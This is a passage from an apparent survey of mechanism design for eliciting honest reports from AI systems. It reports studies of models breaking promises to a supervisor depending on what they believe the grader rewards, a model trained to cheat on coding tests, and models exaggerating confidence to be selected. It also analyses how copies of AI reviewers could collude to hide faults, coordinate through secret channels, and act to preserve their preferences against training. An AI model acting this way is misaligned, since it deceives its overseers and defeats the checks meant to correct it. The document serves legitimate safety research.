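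The documents must describe both the grader's preference and the users'. A model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. All four came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, without safety training. The paper reports results from 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and an invented law changed much less. The growth was clear in some evaluations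 and mixed in others.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 trials per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

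The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so one can't conclude from the 9 percent alone that training had made it honest. Its behavior is closer to a computed best reply than to honesty by training, although the reply is to a grader and the experiment doesn't test whether the model predicts other agents' lies.

The trend comes from a single training run, and models with safety training may behave differently. But a second kind of evidence links reinforcement learning to this behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

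Strategy-proofness guarantees that truthful reporting is optimal for a language model only if the model's objective matches the payoffs the mechanism designer assumed. For example, a bidding model might act on the assumption that its grader rewards winning auctions. Truthful bidding would then no longer be dominant, because a higher bid wins more often.

### A population of different models and prompts

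A designer who uses a well-known strategy-proof rule and describes it in the usual words can reasonably expect mostly truthful reports from strong models. She shouldn't infer that the same models would be truthful under a rule that rewards lying. Nor can she treat them as naive, since the experiments showing that models aren't unconditionally honest don't show whether they expect others to lie.

The designer often can't control the prompts, because each model's owner writes them. When Zhu and colleagues told models to be risk-averse, the average underbid grew from $2.67 to $4.71. When they told Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk, it overbid by $8.40 on average. Neither attitude to risk changes the best bid in this auction. These bidders are more like Eliaz's faulty agents, who may do anything, than like strategic agents. A guarantee that covers only Nash equilibria, such as Nishizaki's, doesn't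 protect the designer against such bidders.

Limits on the number of misreporting agents are also harder to rely on when many agents run the same model. In the sealed-bid plans that Zhu and colleagues collected from the older models, about 40 percent exactly duplicated another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value. If 60 of 100 bidders use one model, a confusing sentence in the rules could mislead all 60. A designer who expects at most ten faulty agents should therefore check how many agents share each model and prompt.

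The experiments offer little evidence about whether models settle into bad equilibria, because in most of them the models played once, without feedback. Shah and colleagues showed models the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning, but models that remember past rounds and meet the same rivals repeatedly might behave differently. Before relying on a mechanism, a designer could run it repeatedly with the models she expects to participate, varying the wording of the rules and the owners' prompts.

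## Mechanisms for eliciting reports from AI systems

Cost limits what a designer can do with human reporters. For example, protecting a ratings site against one person who controls many accounts can be very expensive. But a reward in AI training is only a number, so the designer can make it a thousand times larger for free. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore assumes that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit.

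On the other hand, the designer knows less about what an AI reporter wants. Most hotel guests want more money, but a model's preferences emerge from training in ways that nobody fully understands, and it may care about the decision its report will influence. Further training can also change those preferences, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model that knows it is in training may act to preserve them.

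Many reporters may also be copies of one model, and these copies can tell the same lie without communicating because they respond to the same prompt in the same way.

Rewards can influence a model in two ways. The model may work out which report will score best, as a strategic agent does, or training may reinforce reports that scored well without the model reasoning about the score. This kind of reinforcement often resembles the naive agent's check, because it compares the scores of alternative answers while holding the rest fixed. But if a single model writes all the answers, each round of training changes them all together.

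### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction for questions that may be too hard for the designer to check. Their method works as follows:

1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one participant (the target) would give exactly the answer it gave.
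3. The expert then reads another participant's answer (the source) and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up each one's earnings.

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the source earns 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10 percent, the source loses 0.69. The expert does not have to decide which answer is correct. It sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, which help it learn how one participant's answers relate to the other's.

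Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. This is because an honest participant's average score measures how much its answer reveals about the others' answers, and no rule for altering answers can make them reveal more.

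This improves on the hotel example, where guests earned more by all saying "good" than by being honest. But uninformative equilibria remain. If every participant always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so nobody earns anything and nobody can gain by being the only one to change. Participants who all swap "yes" and "no" also earn as much as honest ones, once the expert expects the swap.

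A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that they are independent draws from the same population and don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody expects to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying alone. This holds with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

$$16x\,\log\!\left(\frac{a}{\delta}+x\right), \qquad \text{where } x = \frac{B}{\epsilon}.$$

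Here $a$ is the number of possible answers, and $B$ is the sum of two limits, one on how much one answer can reveal about another and one on how much beliefs can differ. With four possible answers, both limits equal to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,474 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence about a case the theorem doesn't cover.

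In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then collected answers to questions in 85 subjects from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was told to deceive. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and they trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the training never used the correct answers. The usual alternative, asking a model to judge each answer directly, recovered less accuracy even with a judge of 7 billion parameters.

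### Why a weak expert can be better

A small expert often worked better than a large one. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations with a yes-or-no measure tend to be low, so the comparison between rows matters more than the size of each correlation.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
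|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can't work out the answer alone must rely on the informant, so honest testimony helps and deceptive testimony harms that juror much more than one who can. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources. In tests of whether scores could identify deceptive participants, direct judging did worse than chance when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size.

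A large gap in size does not guarantee good results, and a small gap can be harmful. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers scored lower on average than incorrect ones. The relationship between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. Across models and topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers. This helps only if those questions resemble the ones the designer can't check.

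Both theorems consider only participants who lie alone. In an initial test of group deception, Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, and results were mixed with three.

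The deceptive participants in these tests were following instructions to deceive. In a separate test, the deceptive model had learned during training on human feedback to mislead people, and peer prediction showed the same advantage from weak experts. None of these models was searching for the joint lie that would earn a group the highest score, so the tests can't show how well the method would work against such a lie.

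### One model as the whole crowd

Peer prediction can also work with a single model that answers the same question many times. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever view the user expresses. They give a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sample 64 responses. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true".

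Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters using Prelec's Bayesian truth serum as the reward. It favours answers that are more common than predicted and rewards accurate predictions of how common each answer will be. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Before training, the model changed its answer to 23 percent of the test questions when the user expressed a view. Afterwards it did so for 4 percent, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The training used no correct answers but worked about as well as the same kind of training with them. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once.

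Because all 64 responses come from the same model, the main danger is that they all follow the same dishonest rule. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a very large group, no shared rule earns a higher average reward for its answers than honesty does. But a model that always says the opposite of what it believes, and predicts accordingly, earns as much as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to stay near honesty because it starts there, and because every mixture of honesty and inversion earns less than either.

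Unanimous answers receive no reward, but training can still lead to them. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses say "true" and all the predictions for "true" are still 80 percent. "True" is more common than predicted and receives $\log(0.94/0.80) = 0.16$ for the answer, while "false" receives $\log(0.06/0.20) = -1.16$. The next round of training therefore makes "false" even rarer. Once all the responses give the same answer and prediction, they receive the same reward, so training no longer changes the model. Two training runs collapsed in this way, including one that gave no reward for accurate predictions.

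Even when the method works, it elicits what the model believes. If the model believes a common myth, honest answers will repeat the myth.

An earlier method paired a model that writes answers with one that checks them, and rewarded them for agreeing. The checker could then do best by approving an answer it knew to be wrong. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead use several checkers built on different base models, and use Kong's determinant formula to reward each according to how its verdicts relate to the others'. Under "mild assumptions", honesty is a dominant strategy when there are at least four answers to check.

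Kong's formula also gives inverted reports the same reward as honest ones. But Chen and colleagues keep each checker close to its starting behaviour, so a checker that starts honest shouldn't drift into inverting its reports. Their method improved factual accuracy by more than 10 percent over existing methods, and with it, models with about 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. Some of this gain may come from taking a majority vote among different models, which would help even without the rewards.

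### Agents whose preferences are unknown

These methods reward good answers, but a designer may also want AI agents to act on what they know, even if they would rather do something else. Bergemann and colleagues show how peer scoring can help. In their model, an agent's type includes its preferences, its abilities and its beliefs about the other agents' types. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Each agent reports its type.
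2. The designer treats the reported type as a forecast of the other agents' reports, and scores this forecast with a quadratic rule like the Brier score.
3. She tells each agent what to do. If they all comply, each agent's reward includes an amount that cancels its reported liking for the result. If any of them disobeys, they all get an infinite penalty.
4. She multiplies the scores by a number large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by misreporting its preferences.

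By Proposition 7 in their paper, this mechanism can make any feasible rule an equilibrium outcome if there are at least two agents and any two types that an agent might have come with different beliefs about the others. If $M$ is the most an agent could gain by misreporting its preferences, and $\delta$ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs, a multiplier of $M/\delta$ is enough. When two types' beliefs are so similar that $\delta$ is 0.001, this multiplier is 1,000 times $M$. Rewards on that scale would be ruinously expensive if paid in money, but not if they are free to give.

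The designer must know what each type believes about the others. Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by having an expert model estimate how answers are related. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents that act repeatedly and whose future permissions can depend on their current actions.

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two agents and two possible types, H and L. Suppose, for instance, that two AI reviewers inspect a software update that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, both find it clean (type H). If it is faulty, exactly one finds the fault (type L), and each is equally likely to find it. The designer wants both reviewers to approve a safe update and block a faulty one, but each reviewer always prefers to approve.

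A reviewer that finds the update clean thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other reviewer did too. A reviewer that finds a fault is certain that the other found the update clean. These beliefs give the following scores.

| Reviewer's own report | Other reports clean (H) | Other reports a fault (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (H) | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault (L) | 1 | −1 |

The designer tells both reviewers to approve the update only if both report that it is clean. Her reward cancels their preference for approval, so if they comply, each reviewer's payoff depends only on its score. When the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that finds the update clean expects a score of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for claiming a fault. A reviewer that finds a fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer always gets the right decision.

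### Bad equilibria in the example, by direct calculation

Proposition 7 shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation, which would rule out the bad ones, to future work. The results below, calculated directly from the scores in the table, show that bad equilibria already exist in this example.

If the other reviewer says "clean" with probability $p$, a reviewer expects $\tfrac19 + \tfrac23 p$ from saying "clean" and $2p - 1$ from reporting a fault. Reporting a fault is better exactly when $p$ is above 5/6. If the other reviewer is honest, $p$ is 2/3 for a reviewer that found the update clean and 1 for one that found a fault, so both do best by telling the truth.

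Suppose the first reviewer always reports a fault and the second always reports "clean", whatever they find. The first earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching. The second earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The designer blocks every update, including the safe ones, and so makes the right decision only half the time.

The reviewers can't improve on this equilibrium together either, because the first already gets the highest possible score and any joint change would make it worse off. The profile is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium. Partial honesty doesn't help, because either reviewer would lose by returning to the truth alone. Multiplying the rewards doesn't help either, because it increases the loss from leaving this equilibrium by the same factor as the gain from being honest with an honest partner.

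If one reviewer is naive and reports truthfully, this equilibrium cannot occur, because the other reviewer's only best reply is to report truthfully too. It can occur when both reviewers are strategic and each expects the other to ignore its own findings.

Reviewers who can make a pact before the inspection could also agree to always say "clean". Each then earns 7/9, more than the 2/3 they average by reporting honestly, and the designer approves every update, including the faulty ones. The pact looks fragile because either reviewer could earn 1 by reporting a fault while the other says "clean".

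However, the shared penalty can make the pact stable. Suppose both reviewers also plan to approve the update whatever the designer tells them. If one breaks the pact by reporting a fault, the designer tells both to block the update, the other approves it anyway, and both get the infinite penalty, so neither can gain by breaking the pact. The designer can remove this threat by penalising only the reviewer that disobeys.

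Even without the threat, the pact is attractive to reviewers that care about their combined score. Together they earn 14/9 by always saying "clean", 12/9 by being honest and 10/9 in the equilibrium where every update is blocked. Training two copies on their combined reward would therefore encourage them to hide faults.

Copies that can't tell which of them is first may be unable to play the equilibrium that blocks every update, since it requires them to take different roles. They could still ignore what they find and each say "clean" at random with probability 5/6. A reviewer then earns the same on average from either report, so this is also an equilibrium, and the designer is again right half the time. It is less stable, though, because a reviewer that switches to honesty still earns 2/3, and once one is honest, the other earns only 16/27 by continuing to report at random.

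### Checking a few reports at random

A designer who can sometimes find out the truth can give much stronger guarantees. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which several models propose answers and a coordinator uses those reported with the most confidence. When the models would benefit from being selected, they raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a Brier score for accuracy cut the increase to 0.070, but about half of the models that could get selected by exaggerating still did so.

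An accuracy score alone does not ensure truthful reports, because selection brings a fixed benefit while the penalty for a small exaggeration is very small. If the benefit is 0.04 and the penalty for an exaggeration of $d$ is $d^2$, any exaggeration smaller than 0.2 is worthwhile if it gets the model selected.

Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism that cancels the benefit of selection. It also charges a selected model for the place it takes from others, pays the model if its answer proves correct, and adds the accuracy score. The designer checks a random sample of answers, including rejected ones, and scales up the payments that depend on these checks to keep the average payment unchanged. For example, if she checks one answer in ten, she multiplies those payments by ten.

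Suppose a model that is 60 percent confident competes for one place with a rival that reports 70 percent. If the model claims 80 percent, it wins the place. It then gains 0.6 on average for being correct and loses 0.7 for displacing the rival, a net loss of 0.1. It also loses 0.04 from its accuracy score. This is a second-price auction with an accuracy score added to break ties. Reporting its true confidence is each model's only best reply whatever the others report, so honest reporting is the only Nash equilibrium, as in the fountain example. Naive and strategic models should therefore both report honestly.

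Collusion is still possible, and Zhou and colleagues say their framework doesn't address it. For example, if the loser is 60 percent confident but reports 50 percent, it raises the winner's reward by 0.1 and lowers its own by only 0.01. Two copies that care about their total reward would do this. The guarantee also fails if selection gives a model a benefit that the designer can't measure and cancel.

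Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that showed the expected payoff from each possible report but left the choice to them, so the experiment didn't test whether models could find the best report under this mechanism unaided. Reports were on average 0.325 away from the models' original beliefs with only the accuracy score, and 0.014 away under the new mechanism. A simpler mechanism that cancelled the benefit of selection and scored accuracy, but didn't charge for displacing others, had a slightly smaller average gap of 0.007.

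Rewarding each model for its own accuracy can also distort reports when models aren't competing for a place. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) finds that when models' beliefs are correlated, the report that earns a model the most reward may differ from its actual belief. Rewarding each model for how much it improves the group's result makes honest reporting a dominant strategy again.

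### Mixing models and limiting communication

A designer with some reviewers she trusts can mix them with the others. Suppose each strategic reviewer thinks there is a probability $h$ that its partner is a trusted, honest one, and the penalty for disobedience falls only on the reviewer that disobeys. If $h$ is above 1/2, direct calculation shows that honesty is the only equilibrium in the software example:

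1. A reviewer that finds the update clean thinks its partner will say "clean" with probability at most $\tfrac23 h + (1-h)$. This is below 5/6, so the reviewer says "clean".
2. A reviewer that finds a fault knows that its partner found the update clean, and by step 1 will say so. It therefore reports the fault.

Preventing the pact takes more trusted reviewers. A member gains 1/9 on average when its partner is also a member and loses 1/18 when its partner is trusted, so members benefit from the pact unless $h$ is at least 2/3. Members must also be unable to tell whether a partner is trusted, or they could lie only to each other.

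The mechanism also depends on how independent the reviewers are. The example assumes that two reviewers never find the same fault, but copies of one model may well notice the same things. If a copy that finds a fault thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other copy found it too, it does better by saying "clean", even if the other copy is honest. A designer who used the example's scores with near-identical copies would give even naive ones a reason to hide faults. UK AISI lists as an open question what exactly "independence" must mean for safety methods that rely on independent models.

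Using different models makes shared errors less likely, but it may not prevent collusion. Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction still identified deception when the participants came from three model families. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on models that set prices, reports that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion, and that pairs of the same model don't collude more strongly than mixed pairs. Setting prices is a different task from reporting, but this result is a reason to test mixed groups for collusion rather than assume that variety prevents it.

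Communication makes pacts easier to form. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models with a secret channel in a bluffing game used it to form explicit alliances against the other players. A designer who keeps reporters apart makes pacts harder to arrange, but she also prevents honest agents from agreeing to leave a bad equilibrium. Keeping them apart does little harm in the software example, because the reviewers have no joint reason to leave the equilibrium in which she blocks every update.

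Cutting off communication between AI systems may not be enough to prevent collusion. UK AISI notes that they might coordinate without communicating, in ways that people wouldn't expect. They might also make credible commitments by showing each other their code or reasoning. Such a commitment could keep the reviewers to their pact even after the designer has removed the shared penalty. For this reason, UK AISI asks which kinds of equilibrium should be used to predict how AI systems will interact.

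Another question is how limits on reasoning will affect what powerful systems do. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models that were shown the payoffs still chose the most profitable report only 87 percent of the time under the new mechanism. Small mistakes needn't matter much, because a model whose expected payoff is within 0.01 of the best possible must report a confidence within 0.1 of its true one. If the designer makes the accuracy score 100 times larger, the same 0.01 allows an error of only 0.01 in the report. The designer can scale up rewards freely if they take no resources to provide, but this helps only if the model's errors in judging its payoffs don't grow with the rewards.
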